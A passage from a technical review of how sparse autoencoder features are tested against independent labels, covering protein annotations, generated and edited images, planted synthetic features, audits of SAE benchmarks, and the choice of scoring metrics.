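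Later studies have used similar tests on larger models. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, found matches for 233 of 476 concepts in the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, and for at most 95 in the 8-million-parameter version. The larger model's features matched about three quarters of the domains but only around 15% of the motifs, which are much shorter. The lenient definition of recall may contribute to that gap, because a feature has more chances to be active at least once in a long region.

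In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a general-purpose language model to predict protein structures and compared its SAE features with 562 concepts for individual residues and 8,714 for whole proteins. They labeled a feature with a concept only if it predicted that concept on new proteins better than the control, an untrained SAE of the same size. By this rule, 13.7% of the features got a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained SAE.

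A larger share of labelled features isn't always better. The protein encoder that supplies the language model's input had a larger share than the language model, at 21.3%, but most of its labelled features detected protein families. Only 7 of 69 types of active site (where an enzyme's reaction takes place) had their own feature in the encoder, compared with 19 in the language model.

Most features in these studies match nothing in the database. They may have no clear meaning, or they may represent concepts that nobody has recorded. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), 41% to 55% of features from two models of gene activity in cells matched no term in standard biological vocabularies. At least 95% of the unmatched features were active together with matched ones, but this is weak evidence that their meanings are related. The study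 sorted nearly all features into just 6 to 12 groups, so almost any feature would have shared a group with a matched one.

### Missing annotations

Swiss-Prot records what biologists have established, and most residues have no annotation for most concepts. When researchers convert the annotations into yes/no labels, unannotated residues become "no". A feature that correctly detects an unrecorded helix (a stretch where the protein chain coils like a spring) then appears to be wrong.

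Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary*, measured how much this matters. They trained linear probes to detect helices and strands (stretches where the chain is nearly straight) in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They scored the probes against both Swiss-Prot and DSSP, a program that uses a protein's three-dimensional structure to assign every residue to a helix, a strand or neither.

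| | F1 against DSSP | F1 against Swiss-Prot | Share of apparent false positives that DSSP confirms | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.85 | 0.41 | 90% | 36% |
| Strand | 0.83 | 0.33 | 61% | 10% |

Most of the apparent errors were therefore correct detections that Swiss-Prot hadn't annotated. DSSP needs a structure as input, and these structures were predicted by another model, AlphaFold. But using Boltz-1's own predicted structures changed the helix score by only 0.06 to 0.08, far less than the difference in score between the two sets of labels. These numbers are for probes, but missing annotations would affect SAE features in the same way.

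Jedryszek and colleagues conclude that scores against sparse annotations are lower bounds, and Lu, Bau and Jin make the same point about their labels. This is always true of precision, as long as the existing annotations are correct. It isn't always true of recall or F1. Suppose a set of proteins has 1,000 helix residues, of which biologists have annotated 400, and consider two features:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
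|---|---|---|
| Active on annotated helix residues | 320 of 400 | 380 of 400 |
| Active on other helix residues | 480 of 600 | 100 of 600 |
| Active on residues outside helices | 50 | 50 |
| Measured precision, recall and F1 | 0.38, 0.80, 0.51 | 0.72, 0.95, 0.82 |
| True precision, recall and F1 | 0.94, 0.80, 0.86 | 0.91, 0.48, 0.63 |

Feature A finds annotated and unannotated helices equally well, so its measured F1 is too low. Feature B detects mainly the annotated ones, so its measured F1 is too high. Feature A is the better detector, but it scores lower because the labels are incomplete. A feature like B could arise if biologists have mostly annotated well-studied protein families and the model has learned those families best.

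Apparent errors can also lead researchers to gaps in the database. Simon and Zou noticed that all but one of the proteins that strongly activated feature f/939 were annotated with a Nudix box, a short pattern of amino acids. Another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein. They also found a protein that is probably missing an annotation for a peptidase S1 domain. In a third case, they used a feature to suggest where certain enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but nobody has confirmed those sites.

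The evidence for the Nudix correction came from InterPro. Adding an annotation only because the feature was active would guarantee agreement and make the label dependent on the feature. Checking only the apparent false positives is also risky, because it can raise a feature's score but never lower it. A fair correction would also require checking some residues where the feature was inactive.

### Amino acids and their surroundings in Boltz-1

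Descriptions of protein features often combine an amino acid with a place, as in "cysteine in a zinc-binding site". *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* tested the two parts separately and found the descriptions much more reliable about the amino acid than about the place.

The study began with 141 features, most of them active fairly rarely. The automated judge, a language model, was given five short stretches of protein, four of which had activated the feature, and had to pick out the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judge was right in 34.3% of 5,640 trials, and for 17 features it was right at least half the time.

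A rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right 36.3% of the time. Of the 17 features that passed when the judge took the test, 16 also passed under this rule. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid was the same as in the other four stretches, the judge was right only 15.3% of the time, no better than guessing. Passing the judge's test was therefore poor evidence that a feature detects anything more than an amino acid.

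The language model had written a one-sentence description of each feature in response to a separate request. For the 17 features that passed, the researchers split each description into a claim about the amino acid and a claim about its context. They matched each claim to a Swiss-Prot annotation, a DSSP category or a sequence pattern before calculating any scores.

All 17 claims about amino acids held. The named amino acids were 6 to 85 times as common among the residues that activated the feature as among residues in general. This was an easy test, because the language model wrote the descriptions from input that showed which residues were highlighted.

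Claims about context need a stricter comparison, with residues of the same amino acid, because some amino acids are more common in certain regions. Feature 331 had the description "glycine in linker or loop regions", and 68% of the glycines that activated it were in such regions. That is 1.85 times the rate for all residues, but only 1.13 times the rate for all glycines, because about 60% of glycines are in loops.

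The study therefore compared activating residues only with others of the same named type, and accepted a claim if the 95% confidence interval for the enrichment was entirely above 1. One description, for tryptophan, didn't mention a context. Of the other 16, 11 held. These are some of the results:

| Description | Enrichment among the named amino acids | 95% interval | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histidine in the HRD motif, part of the active site of many kinases | 114 | 68–178 | yes |
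| Lysine or arginine at a binding or active site | 20.3 | 12.8–29.6 | yes |
| Histidine or cysteine that binds zinc | 13.0 | 9.2–18.1 | yes |
| Glycine in linker or loop regions | 1.13 | 1.07–1.19 | yes |
| Proline at structural boundaries | 0.94 | 0.92–0.95 | no |
| Leucine or isoleucine at the end of a helix | 0.77 | 0.51–1.06 | no |
| Glutamate at the start of a helix | 1.95 | 0.70–3.47 | no |

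The total of 11 out of 16 combines very different results. The HRD feature was active on 9 of the 23 HRD motifs in the data, and in proteins with the motif it wasn't active on any other histidine. The glycine feature passed, but with an effect so small that the label "glycine" alone would describe it almost as well.

The five failures also differ from one another. The proline feature was active on 86.5% of all prolines, so its description should have been just "proline". Two others, including the one for glutamate, had only four and seven activating residues in the claimed context, too few to judge whether their descriptions were correct.

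Incomplete annotation may affect these results too. Only 17% of the lysines and arginines that activated the binding-site feature were at annotated sites, although this was 20 times the usual rate. The rest may be false positives or unrecorded sites.

Descriptions of context were more reliable for selective features. Ten of the 17 features were active on only a small fraction of their amino acid's occurrences, and the context claim held for nine of them. It held for only two of the six testable features that responded more broadly.

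The labels in this study were not fully independent. The language model that wrote the descriptions was given Swiss-Prot annotations near the highlighted residues, so it could have copied its descriptions from the database used to check them. For the HRD feature, it was given a note marking the residue next to the histidine as an active site. When the researchers removed every protein shown to the language model, all the verdicts stayed the same. When they removed every protein that had supplied any example of a feature, two features had too few activating residues left to test, and a third feature no longer passed. The labels for helices, strands and loops came from structures that Boltz-1 had predicted, so an error by Boltz-1 could affect both the feature and the label.

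## Synthetic test data: generated examples, paired inputs and planted features

Annotators and databases provide labels for existing inputs, which may include too few examples of a rare concept. Researchers can instead create pictures of the concept with an image generator, or edit a photograph so that only one thing in it changes. They can also build artificial activations from features they chose themselves, without using pictures or text.

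### Pictures drawn from a description

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, built a test for descriptions of neurons in image models around generated pictures. It has three steps:

1. Use the description, such as "submarine", to prompt an image generator for 50 pictures.
2. Run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and record the neuron's average activation on each.
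3. Compare the two sets of activations.

Each picture's prompt serves as its label, since a picture generated from the prompt "submarine" is supposed to show a submarine. The main score, the AUC, is the chance that a random generated picture activates the neuron more strongly than a random control photograph, so guessing would give 0.5. A second score, the mean activation difference (MAD), subtracts the average activation on the controls from the average on the generated pictures, then divides by the standard deviation of the controls. If the controls average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the generated pictures average 3, the MAD is 4.

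Kopf and colleagues checked the method on the output neurons of four image classifiers, whose meanings they already knew because training assigns each of these neurons a class. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the network, while random class names scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

They then compared methods that write descriptions for neurons inside a network. Across six networks, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96, while MILAN scored between 0.44 and 0.65, which is close to guessing. INVERT had a small advantage because it picks its descriptions by maximising the AUC on real images.

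Ordinary photographs, like random passages of text, are easy negatives. A neuron that responds to both submarines and bagpipes would score about as well on "submarine" as a pure submarine detector, because few of the control photographs show bagpipes.

### When the generator gets the picture wrong

The generator may leave the concept out of some pictures. Suppose a neuron detects a concept perfectly, but 40% of the generated pictures don't contain it. Those pictures rank no higher than the controls, so the AUC is about 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the description looks worse than it is. MILAN's descriptions included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which are hard to depict. Kopf and colleagues think this contributed to MILAN's low scores, but argue that a good description should be easy to understand anyway. That argument is fair for "nothing" but less so for "white areas",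 which a program could find in real photographs.

The wording of the prompt matters too. Kopf and colleagues tried five prompts with two generators and measured how closely the results resembled real photographs of the same class. The most detailed prompt did best with one of the generators, Stable Diffusion XL. Close-up prompts suited objects, and a plain "photo of" suited scenes. This check can't be used for concepts that lack real photographs, which are the ones where generated images are most needed. For those, someone has to look at the images and discard the bad ones before seeing any activations.

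A generator may also add things that usually accompany the concept. If every picture of a tennis ball includes a green court, a neuron that responds to courts will pass a test for "tennis ball". Pictures of empty courts, and of tennis balls on a kitchen table, would show which of the two the neuron responds to.

Generated pictures may also share a style that the control photographs lack, such as dramatic lighting. A neuron that responds to this style would score well on any description. The low scores for random class names suggest that this wasn't a problem for the output neurons, but those neurons had been trained to recognise objects, and neurons in earlier layers may be more sensitive to style. A simple safeguard is to use generated pictures of other concepts as controls, so that both sets have the same style.

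The choice of generator can also make the test less independent. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) used CoSy to evaluate a system that searches for descriptions of neurons. A language model proposes a concept, a generator produces five images of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The language model then receives the scores and proposes another concept, usually for ten rounds. For one neuron, the best initial candidate, "pool table", scored 0.88, while "weightlifting", proposed in the third round, scored 1.46.

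LINE's descriptions had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the next best method. LINE and CoSy both used Stable Diffusion XL, so the search could select a description because of a quirk in how that generator draws it, and the same quirk would raise the description's test score. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran the search with a different generator, the AUC fell to 0.93, while results on a test with real photographs stayed about the same. The shared generator therefore explains only a small part of LINE's lead. Zaigrajew and colleagues also suspect that CoSy gives specific concepts higher scores than broad ones.

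### Matching features to attributes

Editing a photograph avoids some of these problems because most of the image stays the same. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried this on a small scale, using an image editor to erase the object named in a neuron's description. When they erased a volcano or a steam train, the corresponding neuron's activation fell nearly to zero. Other erasures failed, and some edited pictures had a different resolution from the originals, which may itself have lowered activations.

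In June 2026, Klotz and colleagues published a much larger test of this kind for SAE features. They trained SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. These models turn each picture into a single list of numbers, so each feature has one value per picture. The labels came from two existing datasets. CUB has bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and COCO has everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object.

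Before editing any pictures, they had to decide which features belonged to which attribute. The simplest way is to choose the single feature with the highest F1, but an SAE may divide an attribute among several features. Here is an invented example with 100 pictures of horses:

| Feature | Horse pictures that activate it | Other pictures that activate it | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
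| B | 40, none of which activate A | 5 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

F0.5 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision P than to recall R. Its formula is 1.25PR/(0.25P + R). Judged by F1, the best single feature is C. Klotz and colleagues instead build a group, using a procedure they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit:

1. Choose the feature with the highest F0.5, which is A.
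2. Set aside the horse pictures that A covers, and find the feature that best matches the remaining 50. This is B.
3. Count the group as active whenever any of its features is active. A and B together cover 90 horses and 5 other pictures, for an F1 of 0.92.
4. Repeat until the group has three features or another feature would no longer raise its F1.

Precision matters more than recall here because a later feature can fill in missed horses but can't undo a false positive.

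These groups matched the attributes better than single features did for all four kinds of SAE tested, on both datasets. Combining the features with the highest individual scores worked badly because those features tend to cover the same pictures. For one SAE with 2,048 features, groups of ten chosen that way scored 0.16 on COCO, compared with 0.40 for groups chosen by the step-by-step method. Both scores are F1 averaged over the attributes, minus the score of an untrained SAE. Even the best groups scored well below linear probes trained on the labels.

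The procedure works when features divide an attribute's examples between them, as A and B do, but not when each feature represents only part of the attribute's meaning. Klotz and colleagues motivate the procedure with an example of the second kind, a striped belly that an SAE splits into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A group that is active when either feature is active would also respond to plain bellies and striped wings, so this case needs a rule that requires both features at once.

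Larger SAEs have more features to choose from, so some will match an attribute by luck. Klotz and colleagues therefore ran the same matching on untrained SAEs with random weights. Their scores rose steadily as the number of features grew from 128 to 4,096, so the researchers subtracted these scores from those of the trained SAEs.

### Changing one attribute

A feature can match an attribute well on existing photographs because it detects something that accompanies the attribute. In one SAE, the top four pictures for the feature that best matched "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had neither the label nor a visible ball. The feature may detect tennis in general. Erasing the ball from a tennis photograph would test this, because a tennis feature should stay active and a ball feature should not.

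Klotz and colleagues used an image editor, Flux2, to make two sets of such pairs. For synCUB, they gave it a photograph of a bird and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, and asked it to change only that attribute, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one. For synCOCO, they had it erase every instance of one kind of object from a scene. They didn't add objects, because a car inserted where a table used to be would often look absurd. (The Serbian sentences described earlier follow the reverse plan, changing the surface and keeping the meaning.)

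A classifier trained on the original COCO photographs approved 2,504 erasures, but people then rejected 903, mostly because part of the object was still there. They rejected every attempt to erase a computer mouse. People checked all 2,534 pairs in the final set, but of the 2,933 bird pairs they inspected only those the classifier had flagged. In a blind check of 150 unflagged bird pairs, they rejected 10.7%, so about a tenth of the uninspected pairs may be faulty. The bird pairs were meant to "differ in exactly one attribute", but the researchers appear to have kept some in which other attributes also changed.

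The response score, which they call TAPAScore, counts how often a group of features switches on or off between the two pictures:

response score = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

A group that switches on counts as +1, one that switches off as −1, and one that stays the same as 0. Suppose 100 birds change from plain to spotted breasts. The "spotted" group switches on for 60 and off for 5, an average change of +0.55. The "plain" group switches off for 40 and on for 10, an average of −0.30. The response score is the first average minus the second, or 0.85. The maximum is 2 for the birds, and 1 for the scenes because nothing is added to them. A feature that is always active scores 0. Because the score doesn't measure strength, a feature that drops from a high value to a barely positive one also scores 0.

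The scores fell almost to zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations. But of three established measures of SAE quality, one barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, another distinguished them only on COCO, and the third gave untrained SAEs higher scores.

A high response score would mean little if every edit disturbed all the features. Klotz and colleagues therefore counted how often the groups for untouched attributes changed. The rate was 12% for the scenes and 21% for the birds. They consider these rates low, though 21% is not negligible. The limit on active features in some of these SAEs can't be the main cause, because the rates were about the same for SAEs without one. Under that limit, exactly 32 features are active on each picture, so a feature that switches on has to displace another. Unintended changes in the edited birds probably account for some of the disturbance.

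### Better matches, worse responses

The two scores sometimes moved in opposite directions as the SAEs grew. This was clearest for TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of the bird photographs. Their match score kept improving up to 2,048 features, but their response score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On the COCO scenes, match scores improved with size for all four types of SAE, while response scores eventually fell for three of them. The fourth, Matryoshka, kept improving up to 2,048 features, although its scores were lower overall.

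This matters because most tests against independent labels use only existing data. A researcher who chose a TopK SAE by how well its features matched the bird attributes would pick the one with 2,048 features, although smaller SAEs responded better when the attributes changed. Neither correct labels nor subtracting the score of an untrained SAE would prevent this mistake.

One possible explanation is that larger SAEs have more features for specific contexts. If most woodpeckers in the dataset have spotted backs, a woodpecker feature matches "spotted back" well, but it detects the wrong thing, since the bird is still a woodpecker after the spots are painted out. The control doesn't correct for this because an untrained SAE has no woodpecker feature. Another possible explanation is that a larger SAE splits the attribute into more features than a group of three can hold. The matched features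 would then only be incomplete, and the edited bird may activate a genuine "spotted back" feature outside the group. Allowing larger groups would help to distinguish the two explanations, since it should restore the response only if the second is right.

The decline was milder with DINOv2 than with CLIP, and it wasn't universal. On the bird data, SAEs with better match scores generally had better response scores too. Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size and advise reporting both scores.

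Pairs are easier to make for text. To test a feature for misspelled variable names, a program can swap two letters in a name and leave the rest of the code unchanged. Nobody has to check the edit unless the swap produces another valid name, which is rare.

### Building activations from known features

Experimenters know for certain only the features they plant, as in the artificial dataset SynthSAEBench. To build it, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first choose 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space and adjust them to reduce their overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable because there are far more directions than dimensions. On average, a direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbor.

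Each direction is a planted feature with a fixed probability of being active, from 40% for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest. To produce one sample, a program does the following:

1. It decides which features are active. Some tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them form family trees, in the way that "golden retriever" belongs under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent can't be active at once.
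2. It draws a strength for each active feature, typically between 4 and 5, and scales each child by its parent. If a parent with an average strength of 5 has a strength of 6, a child drawn at 4 becomes 4 × 6/5 = 4.8.
3. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant offset.

About 34 features are active in a typical sample.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then train SAEs on 200 million samples. They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 features, because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer features than the models do. They measure recovery in two ways. First, they pair each SAE feature with a different planted direction, choosing the pairs with the highest total cosine similarity, and average the similarities. Second, they treat each SAE feature as a detector for the planted feature with the closest direction and compute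 its F1 score.

The best SAEs had an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the labels reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most common planted features. Earlier comparisons with chess positions and first letters found similar gaps, but those may have arisen because the language model didn't represent the concept as the researchers had defined it. Here every concept is a single direction by design, so the shortfall comes from the SAEs.

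The data also revealed a problem that would be hard to spot in a real model, where researchers can measure how accurately an SAE reproduces the activations but not how well it recovers the true features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their active features one at a time, reproduced the activations more accurately than any other type but recovered the planted features poorly. When the experimenters represented the same features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs reproduced the activations even more accurately and recovered the features even less well.

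### An audit of SAE benchmarks

In May 2026, Chanin used planted features to check the benchmarks that researchers use to compare SAEs. Two of these benchmarks remove features. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading shortcut, such as recognising doctors by their gender because every doctor in its training data was a man. The test removes the N features most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's lost accuracy returns. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses classifiers for several professions. It removes the N features most important to one classifier and measures how much more accuracy that classifier loses than the others. A third benchmark, sparse probing, measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few SAE features.

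Chanin rebuilt these tests with planted features in place of gender and profession, and ran them on 35 SAEs of five types. A useful benchmark should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as their true recovery does. This table gives the rank correlations with the first recovery measure, the average similarity of directions:

| Benchmark | Few features | More features | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
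| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 features used) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 features removed) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 features removed) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 500 features removed, SCR tended to give better SAEs lower scores. One likely reason is that a good SAE stores the shortcut in one or two features, so removing the other 498 only does damage. A worse SAE spreads the shortcut over many features, so removing hundreds of them helps.

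SCR looks acceptable at its standard setting of ten features, but it failed another check at that setting. Chanin had built a perfect SAE by hand, with 4,096 of the planted directions and their exact activations, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it did.

TPP scores had almost no relationship with recovery at the standard setting, which is also ten. The correlations at higher settings are weaker evidence for TPP than they appear, because a control produced correlations too. In that control, Chanin ran TPP on planted features too rare for these SAEs to be expected to learn. The scores should have had little to do with recovery, but the correlations were between 0.42 and 0.75.

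Chanin also followed four SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B through training. With 500 features removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on. At the standard setting, SCR fell for two of the four. Longer training might really make an SAE's features worse, and nobody can rule that out for a language model. With the planted features, however, the true quality is known, and SCR still moved in the opposite direction. The two experiments together make a stronger case against SCR than either does alone.

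Sparse probing did best, but with 16 features it could no longer separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Nearly every trained SAE detected single planted features with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' average similarity to the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Researchers can also plant a fault in a real SAE. Chanin shuffled the directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each feature was active on the same text as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The sparse probing score was 0.858 before and 0.857 after, and the score for automated descriptions stayed at 0.790. Both benchmarks use only the features' activations, as does a test against input labels. The score on a benchmark that changes the features and measures the effect on the model's output dropped from 0.697 to 0.290. A feature can therefore match its labels perfectly even when its direction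 is useless for changing what the model does.

### How far planted features resemble real ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the number of planted features, how often they occur together and how they are arranged in trees, but they acknowledge that nobody knows the right values for a language model. They also represented every concept as a single direction, although some concepts in real models may need several dimensions. Real models may have other properties that nobody has thought to include.

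A benchmark that passes on one version of the synthetic data may fail on another. Chanin repeated part of the audit on three variants of the data, with five trained SAEs for each. At the standard setting, SCR's rank correlation with recovery was +0.90 when the features' strengths varied more, and −0.10 when the features were active 1.5 times as often. Five SAEs are too few for a precise estimate, since swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90. Researchers also don't know which version of the data is closest to a real model.

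SAEs trained on the artificial data behave much like SAEs trained on language models. In both cases, Matryoshka SAEs are better at detecting concepts than at reproducing activations, probes outperform SAE features, and allowing more features to be active at once raises recall and lowers precision. This makes the data useful for finding out why SAEs fail, but different causes can produce the same patterns. For example, probes would also outperform SAE features in a model whose concepts were not single directions, provided that a probe could still separate them.

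Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs, not the assumption that concepts are directions. Their experiment shows that SAEs fall short even when the assumption holds. It can't show that the assumption holds in language models, where the assumption may be false and SAEs may also fall short.

Planted features also have no verbal meaning. Chanin couldn't use them to test automated descriptions because there was no text to describe. Researchers can use planted features to check whether an SAE or a benchmark works under known conditions, but they need labelled legal text to test whether a particular feature detects legal text.

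## Scoring the match between a feature and its labels

Different metrics can give very different impressions of how well a feature matches its labels. Suppose a text has 1,000,000 tokens, 1,000 of them carry the concept, and the feature is active on all of these and on 9,000 others. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is 10%, because nine in ten of its activations are on tokens without the concept.

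### Metrics for a rare concept

The simplest metrics use four counts. This example has 1,000 true positives (TP, feature active and concept present), 9,000 false positives (FP, feature active but concept absent), no false negatives (FN, feature inactive but concept present) and 990,000 true negatives (TN, feature inactive and concept absent).

| Metric | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all tokens | 0.991 |
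| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and TN / (TN + FP) | 0.995 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.10 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.10 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.18 |

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank features in the same order.

Balanced accuracy is high because the 9,000 false positives are less than 1% of the tokens without the concept, although they are 90% of the feature's activations. Plain accuracy is even less useful here, because a feature that was never active would score 0.999, higher than the feature in the example.

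F1 is a better choice only if the test set has a realistic base rate. If half of the test tokens carried the concept and the feature made errors at the same rates as before, its precision would be 0.991 and its F1 0.995. A balanced test set therefore hides the problem as much as balanced accuracy does. The first-letter rule described earlier scored well on a balanced sample for the same reason.

### What a threshold throws away

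All of these metrics treat a feature as either active or inactive, which ignores how strongly it activates. Three other metrics keep some of that information.

- **Correlation** is the average of (a − mean of a) × (c − mean of c), divided by the standard deviations of a and c, where a is the activation and c is the label (1 or 0).
- **AUC** is the chance that a random token with the concept has a higher activation than a random token without it, counting ties as half.
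- **AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, comes from lowering the threshold step by step. At each step, the researcher multiplies the precision by the increase in recall, then adds up the results.

Here are three versions of the feature in the example. All three are active on the same 10,000 tokens, so each has an F1 of 0.18 at a threshold of zero.

| Activation on the 1,000 tokens with the concept | Activation on the 9,000 others | Correlation | AUC | AUPRC |
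|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

If the feature's activation is 5 on the concept and 1 on the other tokens where it fires, it is a perfect detector at any threshold between 1 and 5. If the strengths are reversed, its 9,000 strongest activations are all on tokens without the concept, yet its AUC is still 0.99. AUC has the same weakness as balanced accuracy, because the feature doesn't fire on nearly all the tokens without the concept, and these are correctly ranked below the tokens with it.

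When the labels are yes or no, correlation drops if a feature's strength varies among the tokens with the concept, even if the feature is never active on the wrong tokens. A feature that was active only on the 1,000 tokens with the concept, at strength 1 on half of them and 9 on the other half, would make no mistakes but have a correlation of only 0.78. It therefore makes sense to report precision, recall and F1 as well, at a threshold chosen in advance. If the researcher picks the threshold by trying several, that choice needs separate data too.

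### Removing and adding labels

A description can be too narrow, like "poodle" for a feature that responds to all dogs, or too broad, like "animal" for the same feature. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 metrics detect these two mistakes. They started with units from image and language models, paired each with its correct or best-fitting concept, and altered the labels:

- In the missing-labels test, they deleted about half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
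- In the extra-labels test, they added positive labels to random inputs until there were about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad.

The score should fall in both tests. A fall counted only if it was more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and over 90% of units had to show one. Both tests were also run on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly, with base rates from about 50% down to 0.01%.

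They treat the description as a predictor of the feature, which swaps the names of precision and recall. Balanced accuracy, AUC and AUPRC also change when the roles are swapped. They label the versions that treat the feature as a detector "inverse". This table uses the detector versions and shows the share of real units whose score fell.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
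| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% |

Adding labels can't lower precision, since an extra label can only turn a false positive into a true one. Deleting labels at random leaves recall the same on average, so recall falls for about half of the units and rises for others. F1 depends on both precision and recall, and for a perfect unit it drops from 1 to 0.67 in both the addition test and the deletion test.

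Most of the other failures come from rare concepts. If a unit perfectly detects a concept with a base rate of 0.1%, deleting half of the positive labels lowers balanced accuracy by only about 0.00025. The opening example is more extreme because the description covers only a tenth of what activates the feature.

The five metrics that passed every test were correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the version of AUPRC that treats the description as the predictor. The detector version of AUPRC failed only when about half of the inputs contained the concept. Doubling the labels then makes nearly every input positive, so precision is close to 1 at any threshold. Few SAE features represent concepts that common, so this failure rarely matters for SAEs.

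Errors in real descriptions aren't random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on one image model using subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The same five metrics passed these tests too.

Passing is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but it is the same as correlation without first subtracting the averages, so it depends on a unit's average activation. In one image model, adding 1 to every activation made cosine similarity almost useless for picking out the correct descriptions, while the other metrics were unaffected. This is more of a risk with neurons than with SAE features, which are zero on most inputs.

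### Units of known function

A metric that falls when labels get worse might still rank descriptions badly. To test for this, Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose function was known, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, and scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate description. They then used AUPRC to measure whether the correct pairings scored higher than the incorrect ones. A perfect metric has an AUPRC of 1, and guessing gives a value close to 0.

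Correlation scored highest, at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867 and the description-as-predictor version of AUPRC at 0.841. F1 and IoU each scored 0.814, recall 0.804 and precision 0.672. The detector version of AUPRC scored only 0.690. This is a reason to prefer correlation for comparing descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues think that metrics that need a threshold lose useful information, and that no single threshold rule suits every unit.

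The detector version of balanced accuracy scored 0.809, almost as high as F1, although it failed the missing-labels test. Most of the incorrect descriptions probably named something unrelated to the unit, which almost any reasonable metric can rule out. These scores are therefore better evidence of whether a metric can identify the right topic than of whether it can identify the right boundary. Output neurons may also differ from hidden features.

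### Mixing top examples with random ones

Labelling is expensive, so many evaluations use a small sample made up of half examples that strongly activate the feature and half random examples. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues used versions of this top-and-random sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues tested it with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. In the extra-labels test, correlation fell for only 60% of units with this sample, compared with 99.9% with all the data.

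The random half is too small to expose a description that is too broad, as in the earlier example of the neuron for "2000". The top half can't expose one either, because the feature is active on all of it. A correlation from such a sample therefore mostly measures precision at high activations.

Oversampling activating inputs is fine if the researcher corrects for it. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 of a million tokens. Someone labels 500 of these and finds the concept on 50, then labels 1,000 of the 990,000 silent tokens and finds it on one. Counting only the labelled tokens gives a recall of 50 out of 51, or 0.98. But each activating token in the sample represents 20 tokens in the text, and each silent one represents 990. The corrected estimate is 1,000 out of 1,990, or 0.50. This estimate is very uncertain. If two of the labelled silent tokens had carried the concept, it would have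 been 0.34, and if none had, it would have been 1.

A rough estimate of where the concept occurs can reduce this uncertainty. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied image models in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, using a model called SigLIP to estimate how likely each picture was to show the concept. They sampled pictures more often if the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate were both far from average, and weighted each picture in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. This needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same accuracy. Labelling every picture for one neuron and one description would have cost about $600. Every picture must have some chance of selection, or the weights can't correct for the ones left out.

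### Labels taken from prompts

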